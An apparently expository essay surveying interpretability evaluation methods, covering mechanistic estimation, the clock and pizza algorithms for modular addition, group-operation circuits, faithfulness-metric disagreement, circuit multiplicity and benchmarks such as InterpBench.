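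One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs, which a laptop can do in well under a second, would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To compete with this, an estimate made from the weights has to be that close, on average, using fewer than about 29 million multiplications. The center would regard this as a major research breakthrough.

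Several readers took up the challenge. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* fits the activity of four hidden units with a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. It reports that the formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance but is far from a complete explanation by the center's standard. Another reader described how the final hidden state encodes the two positions, and was asked to use this description to estimate accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Both results would be good by most of the earlier tests, but they don't count under this one until someone can use them to calculate the network's behaviour.

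*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) calls this goal a "practical intermediate target" but still describes it as surprisingly difficult to reach.

### Wide networks with random weights

The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the kind of calculation used above for the absolute-value network. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the units' averages, how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the units' distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking cumulants of higher order takes more computation but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

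For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, their best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that used the most computation did worse than sampling. They also prove, for a simplified class of activation functions and a fixed number of layers, that the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width once the required error is small enough. These results all measure computation in arithmetic operations. Their code does less well when measured by running time, because steps that contribute few operations take up most of that time.

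The advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output crossed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, their typical error was below 30%, whereas that many sampled runs would nearly always have included no such event. The center cares most about this application because an AI system's worst failures may be too rare to turn up in testing.

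The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports methods competitive with sampling for several other random problems. The center has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

The presumption of independence is easier to justify for random weights, which have little hidden structure to violate it, than for trained weights, because training creates such structure. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random. The Alignment Research Center researcher concedes that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure.

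### Estimates that nobody can follow

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center expect that an explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and that an algorithm will read it. The center calls this "a non-human understanding" and is not trying to make networks intelligible to people.

In one way this fits Feynman's benchmark very well, but he had in mind a physicist who could also answer other questions. Wu and colleagues' program treats every random network alike and uses no explanation of any particular one. It estimates the average output very accurately but doesn't let its user predict what the network will do with a given input. It would be more natural to say that Wu and colleagues understand random networks in general, and that the average output of this one needs no further explanation.

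A bad explanation can also pass by simply stating the answer, which the estimator then repeats. The center's remedy is to ask for estimates in many randomly chosen contexts, too many for the explanation to list. A guess can also do well without any explanation. If all networks of a certain kind are about 95% accurate, then "95%" is a good estimate for each of them. This is presumably why the *AlgZoo* challenge suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the error over the noisy versions. For events with probability below 1/n, where n is the number of sampling runs, guessing zero beats sampling. Beating sampling on such events therefore means little unless the estimate also beats guessing zero.

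Selective arguments are harder to guard against. When *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimated number of prime pairs. Other known connections lower the estimate, leaving it only about 30% above where it started. Mentioning only the first connection would therefore make the estimate worse, even though the argument is true. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments can do this. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that responds to sound arguments but not to spurious ones, and they knew of none that met even their six basic requirements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

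The structure may also be hidden in the weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no feasible study of the finished network would produce the explanation that the estimate needs. The center's answer is to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. An outside investigator who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

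## Modular addition under every test

Interpretability researchers often choose a small transformer that adds two whole numbers *modulo* 113 as their example of a network they understand. It gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, say that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm it learned.

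The network has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and about 227,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs within about 1,400 passes, but needed around 10,000 before it could answer the rest. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

### Adding angles

The algorithm is easier to follow with a modulus of 12, where each number can be an angle on a clock face, 30° per step. Adding 9 and 5 means adding 270° and 150°. The sum, 420°, is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

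The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. Two school identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.5

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = 0.87

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

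With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own *frequency*, the number of times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. Adding the scores gives the right answer a clear lead. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the logit for an answer *c* was approximately

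Σ α*ₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* runs over the five frequencies and α*ₖ* is the strength of each.

### The original evidence

A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix that turns MLP neurons into logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. A simple formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons.

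Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss on pairs it had not trained on:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The 433 neurons follow their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten directions pass from the MLP to the logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All other frequencies removed from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits replaced by the five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
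| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network can't do the task without the ten directions. The paper also reports retraining the network from four other random starting points. Those networks used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, and the same ablations had the same effects.

Loss recovered would be useless here, because every row except the last recovers 100% to six decimal places. The raw losses are more informative but harder to interpret. Removing everything outside the five frequencies cuts the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the logits is mildly harmful noise. But the five cosines then have a lower loss than the network itself, so they can't be a complete description of it. Working out how confident the network is on a particular pair would require some of what the ablation removed.

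The best support for the account may come from earlier in training. At each stage, Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, and this loss began to fall while the ordinary test loss was still flat. Using the explanation, they could therefore see the general solution forming, thousands of passes before it affected the test loss.

### Counting the bits

Description length gives a strange ranking when all one has to send is the network's answers:

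| Description | Bits | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, at 16 bits each | 3.6 million | Answers and logits |
| A table of all 12,769 answers | 87,000 | Answers |
| The five-cosine formula | About 400 | Answers, and 95% of the variance in the logits |
| "(a+b)%113" | 72 | Answers |

The weights take over 40 times as many bits as the lookup table. The 400 bits allowed for the formula consist of 22 for choosing five frequencies out of 56, 40 for their strengths, and the rest for writing the formula down. The shortest description is the statement of the task in the last row, which anyone could write without seeing the network.

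The Fourier account does better if the logits have to be sent too. There are 113³ of them, or about 1.4 million. Explaining 95% of their variance saves about 2.2 bits on each, or 3.1 million bits in total. Someone who knew only the right answers could explain roughly 9% of the variance at best, which would save less than 100,000 bits. So we can distinguish a mechanism from a restatement of the task by testing it on the logits, but not by testing it on the answers alone.

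But if the logits have to be exact, the formula needs corrections, which make it longer than the weights. At 8 bits per logit, the corrections would take about 8.4 million bits, more than twice as many as the weights. Whether the network counts as compressed depends on whether the corrections are worth including, and there is a good case for leaving them out because they slightly raise the loss.

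### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They named the algorithm described above "the clock" and the new one "the pizza".

A clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention fixed at a constant, so that the network could only average its two inputs before the MLP. On the 12-hour circle, the average of the points for 9 and 5 lies at 210°, half as far from the centre as they are. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°, so the answer is still 2.

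The MLP can double an angle because two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| approximates cos 2*t*. The same expression shifted by 45° approximates sin 2*t*. At *t* = 210°, the two expressions equal 0.37 and 0.71, which together give a direction of 63°. The correct direction is 60°, and the nearest wrong answers are at 30° and 90°. The two expressions contain four absolute values, so eight neurons are enough for a usable version of the pizza algorithm.

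The pizza algorithm's weakness is that opposite points average to the centre. On the 12-hour circle, 2 and 8 are opposite, and so are 3 and 9, so the network can't distinguish 2 + 8 from 3 + 9, although the answers are 10 and 0. The clock algorithm doesn't have this problem. This difference gives a prediction that could easily have been wrong. When Zhong and colleagues left each network only one of its circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

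The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention. Stronger attention favoured the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to it. Networks using either algorithm reached 100% accuracy.

Most networks did not clearly use either a clock or a pizza. Of the transformers that reached full accuracy on the held-out sums, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings. The cutoff was strict, so some of the others may well have used a clock or a pizza with less tidy circles. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work.

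### Opening the MLP

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons computed the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues ran the pizza network's MLP on every input to check that it doubles angles. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues examined the weights of networks with constant attention to find out why the MLP does this.

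They found that each neuron has a preferred input angle φ and contributes to the answers at an angle of almost exactly 2φ. These preferred angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle. Summing over the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron, and the exact area is a known integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*s* + φ)] cos(*t* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2*s* − *t*)

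Here *s* is the angle halfway between the inputs and *t* is the angle of a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when *t* is twice *s*, so the right answer gets the highest score. The eight-neuron pizza above is a very crude version of this sum, while a trained network has 512 neurons divided among a few frequencies.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum was within 3% to 5% of the integral. They proved bounds on that error without running every input, using only the widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope the curve can have. The bounds were between 48% and 70%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation is at least partly true of the MLP, but these bounds are far above the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling, which they don't know how to calculate efficiently. The bounds cover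 only the MLP's main computation and don't guarantee the network's accuracy.

The account didn't hold everywhere. Out of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched.

Yip and colleagues also found that identifying an algorithm from its outputs can be misleading. The clock's formula fitted their pizza network's logits with an *R*² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza's own formula. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer for nearly opposite inputs. Zhong and colleagues had seen these extra circles and thought they mattered little, because the network was 99.7% accurate without them. The circles do have little effect on the network's answers, but they matter more to its logits.

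The clock formula's 95% fit to the original network is therefore weak evidence that the network used the clock algorithm, since a network using the pizza algorithm can score higher. Better evidence comes from inside the network, where Nanda and colleagues found that two of the attention heads compute products of cosines and sines at a single frequency. The pizza algorithm can't do this because its attention is constant.

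### Rival explanations for shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is a *group*, a set of things with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the Fourier account to such groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They proposed that a network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, as the clock combines rotations. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights came from the entries of a single family of such matrices.

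Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and described how it finds the answer by elimination. Suppose a neuron responds to whether the first card ends up third, which happens in 24 of the 120 shuffles. If the combined shuffle puts the card there, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it outputs zero. Otherwise it can fire, which counts in favour of the other 96 shuffles. With enough neurons of this kind, only one answer remains. Sets like those 24 are called *cosets*, and Stander and colleagues found that the neurons' weights were nearly constant on them. They also intervened on the activations, and the results fitted their account.

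These are the two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use as a warning. Jaburi helped resolve the conflict in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, written with Wilson Wu, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross. They found that both observations about single neurons were correct in every network they examined, but that both groups had missed how the neurons fit together.

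The missing structure is easiest to picture with four cards. If one card sits at each corner of a tetrahedron, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. For five cards, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The sum of the neurons' outputs depends only on how a proposed answer differs from the right one, so if an ideal network of this kind is right on one input, it is right on every input.

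That property makes a short proof possible. A program builds the ideal network, runs it once, and then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. Wu's team tried this on 100 networks trained on the five-card group, and wrote a second program based on the coset account:

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
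| Points that trade places | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The average is 50.4% because the program proved nearly 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest. Wu's team found no departure from their explanation in 55 networks, and the average bound for these was 91.7%.

The 0% for cosets is harder to interpret. Supporters of a rival explanation wrote that proof, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been needlessly pessimistic in places. The coset account also doesn't specify several things, such as how strongly a neuron should respond when its inputs don't cancel, and the program has to use the worst case for each. The score therefore shows that the account is incomplete but doesn't show that it is false.

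I find two other pieces of their evidence more persuasive. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true. The results still seemed to support that explanation, so the interventions had been poor evidence for it. Their account also explains a puzzling result from the earlier work, that networks learned one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first family needs only five points and 25 neurons, whereas the second needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons.

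### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the differences between these accounts are superficial, because clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. With a modulus of 12, for example, the exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. If those remainders are 2 and 1 respectively, the number must be 5, because each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset and only 5 lies in both.

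Since 113 is prime, its only factors are 1 and itself. But a neuron that fires when a cosine is positive narrows the answer down to numbers that lie near each other on the circle for that cosine's frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Neurons at several frequencies pick out different sets, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the theorem implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by 10% of the highest possible score. The networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five frequencies, but the match is only rough because a different margin would give a different number. The logarithmic trend held across a wide range of moduli. When the modulus was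 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use the frequencies that give exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in MLPs of up to four layers and kept 100% accuracy. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

McCracken and colleagues give good evidence that neurons follow sine waves, but their unification gives up a lot of detail. Any cosine is positive on one continuous stretch of its circle, so a neuron that follows a cosine fires on an approximate coset almost by definition. Because the account covers both the clock and the pizza, it can't predict which network will fail on opposite inputs when it has only one circle left. As with causal scrubbing, a vaguer hypothesis passes more easily. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that the claim extends to all groups, and they did not test the groups between simple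 addition and full sets of shuffles.

More recent work has extended the Fourier account to networks that multiply modulo a prime. These networks appeared to use every frequency at once, so researchers thought their algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to placing the numbers round the circle in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 4 equal to 3⁴. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. With the numbers placed in order of their exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and can be seen to run the clock algorithm.

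Other researchers ask why training finds these solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes frequencies competing within each neuron, and which one comes to dominate depends on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes such analyses for assuming the Fourier description from the start, and tries to derive it from the statistics of the training data.

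*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) comes close to the test of writing equivalent weights. It extracts the angles from MLPs trained on very noisy labels and builds idealised networks from them. The originals were 0.40% accurate and the idealised versions 95.8%. The paper concludes that the right algorithm was already present. That may be right, because the angles did follow the expected pattern, but the idealised networks reproduce almost none of the originals' behaviour. The idealisation may also supply much of the algorithm itself. Building networks the same way from random weights would show how much.

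### Verdicts by test

No single network has undergone all of these tests, so the table below combines results from several networks. "Not reported" means that none of the studies above describes such a test, though someone else may have run one.

| Test | Network | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a written explanation | – | Not reported | Knowing the task would be enough to predict every answer, so readers would have to predict logits or the effects of damage |
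| Replacing parts | Modulo 113 | Formulas for 433 neurons raise the loss by 3% | Pass, for those neurons |
| Isolating a circuit | Modulo 113 | Ten directions are enough, and the network fails without them | Pass, though only by deleting the rest |
| Causal scrubbing | – | Not reported | None |
| Changing the network on purpose | Modulo 59 | With one circle left, the pizza fails where predicted | Pass |
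| Swapping activations between runs | – | Not reported | None |
| Writing weights by hand | MLPs with noisy labels | Idealised networks far outperform the originals | Fail as a reconstruction |
| Weights written or read by a language model | – | Not reported | None |
| Description length | Modulo 113 | Not reported; by the arithmetic above, about 400 bits against 87,000 for the answers | Pass for the answers, but so does restating the task |
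| Proof length, modular addition | Modulo 59 | MLP error proved to be at most 48% to 70%, when it is really 3% to 5% | Partial |
| Proof length, shuffles | Five cards | 50.4% accuracy proved on average, and 0% from cosets | Pass for about half the networks |
| Mechanistic estimate | – | Not reported | None |

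## When the tests disagree about how much is understood

The results on modular addition include a 3% rise in loss, a description of about 400 bits and a proof that guarantees 50.4% accuracy on average. Someone judging a claim of understanding may have to decide what several such scores mean together. In the table below, the zero point is the score that should count as no understanding, which often differs from zero on the published scale.

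| Test | What it measures | Unit | Zero point | What can pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a written explanation | How well a reader predicts outputs or activations | Correlation, or share of neurons above a cutoff | A reader who knows only the task | A vague label, if most of the inputs fit it |
| Replacing parts | Damage to the network's predictions | Share of loss recovered | The network with the part ablated | An accurate copy that nobody has read |
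| Replacing parts, on a compute scale | The same damage | Share of the original training compute | An untrained network | The same copy |
| Isolating a circuit | How much of the behaviour survives | Share of the logit difference, or a divergence | A random circuit of the same size | A "circuit" that includes nearly everything |
| Causal scrubbing | Damage from swaps that should do none | Share of loss recovered | A constant guess | One box labelled "computes the answer" |
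| Editing | Intended effects and side effects | Share of edits that succeed | The same edit in a random place | Trial and error |
| Swapping activations | Whether swaps have the predicted effects | Share of swaps | The same search on a random network | A matching function that does the computing itself |
| Writing weights by hand | Match with the original's units and outputs | Correlation, or share of outputs | A version by someone who never studied the network | Copied weights |
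| Description length | Length of the explanation plus corrections | Bits | Sending the behaviour with no explanation | Weights stored less precisely |
| Proof length | Guaranteed accuracy and the cost of checking it | Accuracy and operations | Checking as many inputs as the same cost allows | A short proof that nobody can follow |
| Mechanistic estimate | Error at a given cost | Squared error and operations | Random runs at the same cost | Guessing zero for a rare event |

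### Why the scores don't combine into one percentage

Some of these units can be converted into each other. OpenAI's two figures for the autoencoder on GPT-4, 98.2% of the loss recovered and 10% of the training compute, are both calculated from the same loss. Anyone with GPT-4's training curve could convert one figure into the other, though the conversion would be different for another network.

Converting between all the units would be possible only if every test measured the same quantity on a different scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Any two tests would then rank any two explanations in the same order. Two tests of the bracket network rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so no such conversion exists. On all strings of twenty brackets, always answering "unbalanced" agrees with the network 98.4% of the time and the counting rule only 84.0%, but the counting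 rule needs fewer bits of corrections.

Percentages are also hard to compare, because each is a share of something different. Suppose researchers can explain 90 of a layer's 100 neurons, and ablating the other ten does 80% of the damage that ablating the whole layer would do. The researchers understand 90% of the layer if we count neurons, but perhaps 20% if we count damage. Any average of the two figures depends on how a judge weights them, and nothing about the network determines those weights. But if one explanation does better than another on every relevant test, a judge can prefer it without choosing weights.

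### Different questions and real conflicts

Researchers who explain single predictions have a similar problem. Their explanations usually give each input feature an importance value, or pick out a few features as the reason for the output. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in a common three-part form: a choice of altered inputs to compare with the original, a way to score the model's response to each, and a way to combine the scores.

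Two of the eight tests measure whether the importance values predict how much the output changes. Three measure whether disturbing the important features changes the output. The other three measure whether the important features are enough to support the output, or whether disturbing the other features leaves the output unchanged.

An example from the paper shows how different candidates can do best on different tests. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Deleting one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

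| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Error in predicting single deletions | Score lost when only the top two features remain | Score lost when the top two are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 (best) | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 (best) | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 (best) |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but the model scores only 1 when it keeps just A's top two features. All three columns are correct. The best explanation depends on whether the user wants to know what happens when one feature changes, which pair comes closest to being sufficient on its own, or which pair's removal lowers the score most.

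Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of such disagreement. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share one idea but make it precise in different ways for different uses, or they may agree exactly on what to measure but get different results because their procedures have errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures differ mainly because "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete requirement, which people have completed in different ways.

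Shanklin and colleagues' eight measures change only the input and leave out tests that alter the model itself, but the measures' three parts also apply fairly well to tests of circuits. The tester chooses what replaces the ablated activations, scores each output by its divergence or by whether the answer matches, and then combines the scores. The tester can average them, for example, which lets errors cancel, or take the worst case, as a proof requires.

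The diagnosis applies less well to research on circuits. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but researchers who study circuits also disagree about whether outputs are the right standard. The clock formula fits the logits of Yip and colleagues' pizza network with an *R*² of 0.98, so a researcher who wants only behavioural faithfulness can accept it, but one who wants explanatory faithfulness has to reject it.

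A judge can check whether two results really conflict by writing each as a complete claim, including the behaviour, the inputs and the tolerated error, and asking whether both could be true. For example, "the clock formula predicts this network's logits" and "this network uses the pizza algorithm" are both true. But if two results concern the same behaviour, "the early layers do most of the computation" and "the late layers do most of the computation" can't both be true.

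*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) produced that second kind of conflict with automated circuit searches on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. The searches differed in seven settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of faithfulness, and used only options from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a standard description of where in the network the behaviour is and how widely it is spread. Of the 7,561 circuits, 41.1% were described as "early layers, spread over many components" and 28.5% as "late layers, few components". Two randomly chosen combinations of settings led to different descriptions 73.2% of the time.

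Much of this came from differences in size, since a search set to keep ten connections has a partly different goal from one set to keep a thousand. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the share fell to 27.1%. That remainder is harder to dismiss, though it comes from one model and one task. More than half of the planned combinations also produced no usable circuit, so the 7,561 overrepresent one of the faithfulness measures.

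### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations can also get a perfect score on the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit in this network by itself, and 85 always gave the right answer. Next, they looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons where swapping activations had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both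 algorithms, 159 in total.

A simpler made-up network shows how one set of weights can be interpreted in two ways. Its first unit, *h*₁, adds the two inputs. Its second, *h*₂, subtracts 0.5 from that sum and turns negative results into zero. The output is 3*h*₁ − 4*h*₂, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
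| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR means "at least one, but not both". Both units increase with the number of ones, so with suitable cutoffs a researcher could label *h*₁ "at least one" and *h*₂ "both", or the other way round. Either labelling fits every row. But suppose the researcher runs the network on two zeros and copies in *h*₁ from a run with a single one. The answer should change to 1 if *h*₁ means "at least one" and stay the same if it means "both". The output becomes 3, so only the first labelling is right about this swap.

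An extra test can therefore eliminate some rival explanations, but the 159 matches had already passed a test of this kind. The total is also high partly because Méloux and colleagues counted circuits separately even if they differed by only one unnecessary connection.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates produced no clear further drop. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

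In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report the same thing in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. They searched with different groups of tokens, some common and some rare. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small transformers that did use different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

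Mahale reports the opposite for his circuits, whose behaviour agreed no more often than expected by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method. A third of his circuits also had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections, which may be too few to do the task at all.

Researchers can also find different circuits because they have too little data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model can overlap little when researchers merely resample the prompts. Using more prompts may fix this instability, but it can't narrow the choice to one circuit if several really fit.

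These results invalidate many claims to have found *the* mechanism of a behaviour. Whether they also invalidate a claim to understand the behaviour depends on how the remaining explanations differ. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that posit different quantities and give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues use them as an example of rival theories that coexist, and few people would conclude that physicists don't understand falling bodies. In other cases the network contains more than one working circuit, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads, and a complete explanation should include them all.

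Surviving explanations cause trouble when they disagree about an intervention that nobody has tried. A researcher who knows only one of them will predict the result confidently and may be wrong. Preferring the smallest explanation won't reliably help, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different account, as Méloux and colleagues point out.

### Networks with known mechanisms

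To learn which tests are accurate, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) pairs 86 compiled programs with more ordinary-looking transformers and uses this benchmark to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, another search method, but the difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. On MIB, another benchmark, a version of EAP-IG has the best average, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

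Geng and colleagues took their ten networks with built-in mechanisms from *InterpBench*. The table below compares known circuits with altered versions of the same size. It gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score.

| Replacement for ablated signals | Misranked pairs, average of ten networks | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other inputs | 3% | 9% |
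| Averages | 5% | 16% |
| Zeros | 31% | 77% |

Some of these errors were very large with zero ablation. In one network, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of pairs, and those circuits were worse by 61 percentage points on average. This is much stronger evidence against zero ablation than any from networks whose mechanisms are unknown.

In another network, the score never misranked a pair that included the known circuit, but with zeros it misranked 18% of pairs in which both circuits were altered versions. A test can therefore be reliable at ranking the correct circuit above an incorrect one but unreliable at ranking two incorrect ones. The latter matters more to researchers working on an ordinary network, because they will usually be comparing imperfect circuits.

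Testing a circuit in less detail than the search that found it can also inflate its score. When a search selects one connection from an attention head, some testers keep all of that head's outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*InterpBench* uses activation swaps to train its networks, so a test based on swaps will probably do better on them than on ordinary networks. These benchmark results also don't cover description length, proofs or mechanistic estimates. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data serve the same purpose for sparse autoencoders. On that data, an autoencoder could explain most of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

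### Virtues, usefulness and full understanding

Even if researchers knew how accurate each test was, they could still disagree about which tests matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to judge explanations by a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. They require a valid explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a causal chain step by step. Among valid explanations, they care most about whether an explanation is simple, is hard to vary, and succeeds on data that nobody had when it was written.

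An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If complexity means length in bits, this is a two-part code with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the combined length of the explanation and its corrections.

Another virtue, *co-explanation*, is the ability to account for several observations together. Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of ½ but implies that they always occur together. The pair then has a probability of ½, rather than the ¼ it would have if the events were independent. If both events happen, the explanation has one bit of co-explanation. Lookup tables do badly on co-explanation because they treat each row separately.

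Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that interpretability research often neglects simplicity, co-explanation and general laws. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the explanatory virtues into account. They also describe three ways to measure simplicity, and acknowledge that these may rank explanations differently. Their list of virtues is useful for noticing what an evaluation has left out, but it includes no way to weigh one virtue against another, so a judge with conflicting scores would still have to decide between them.

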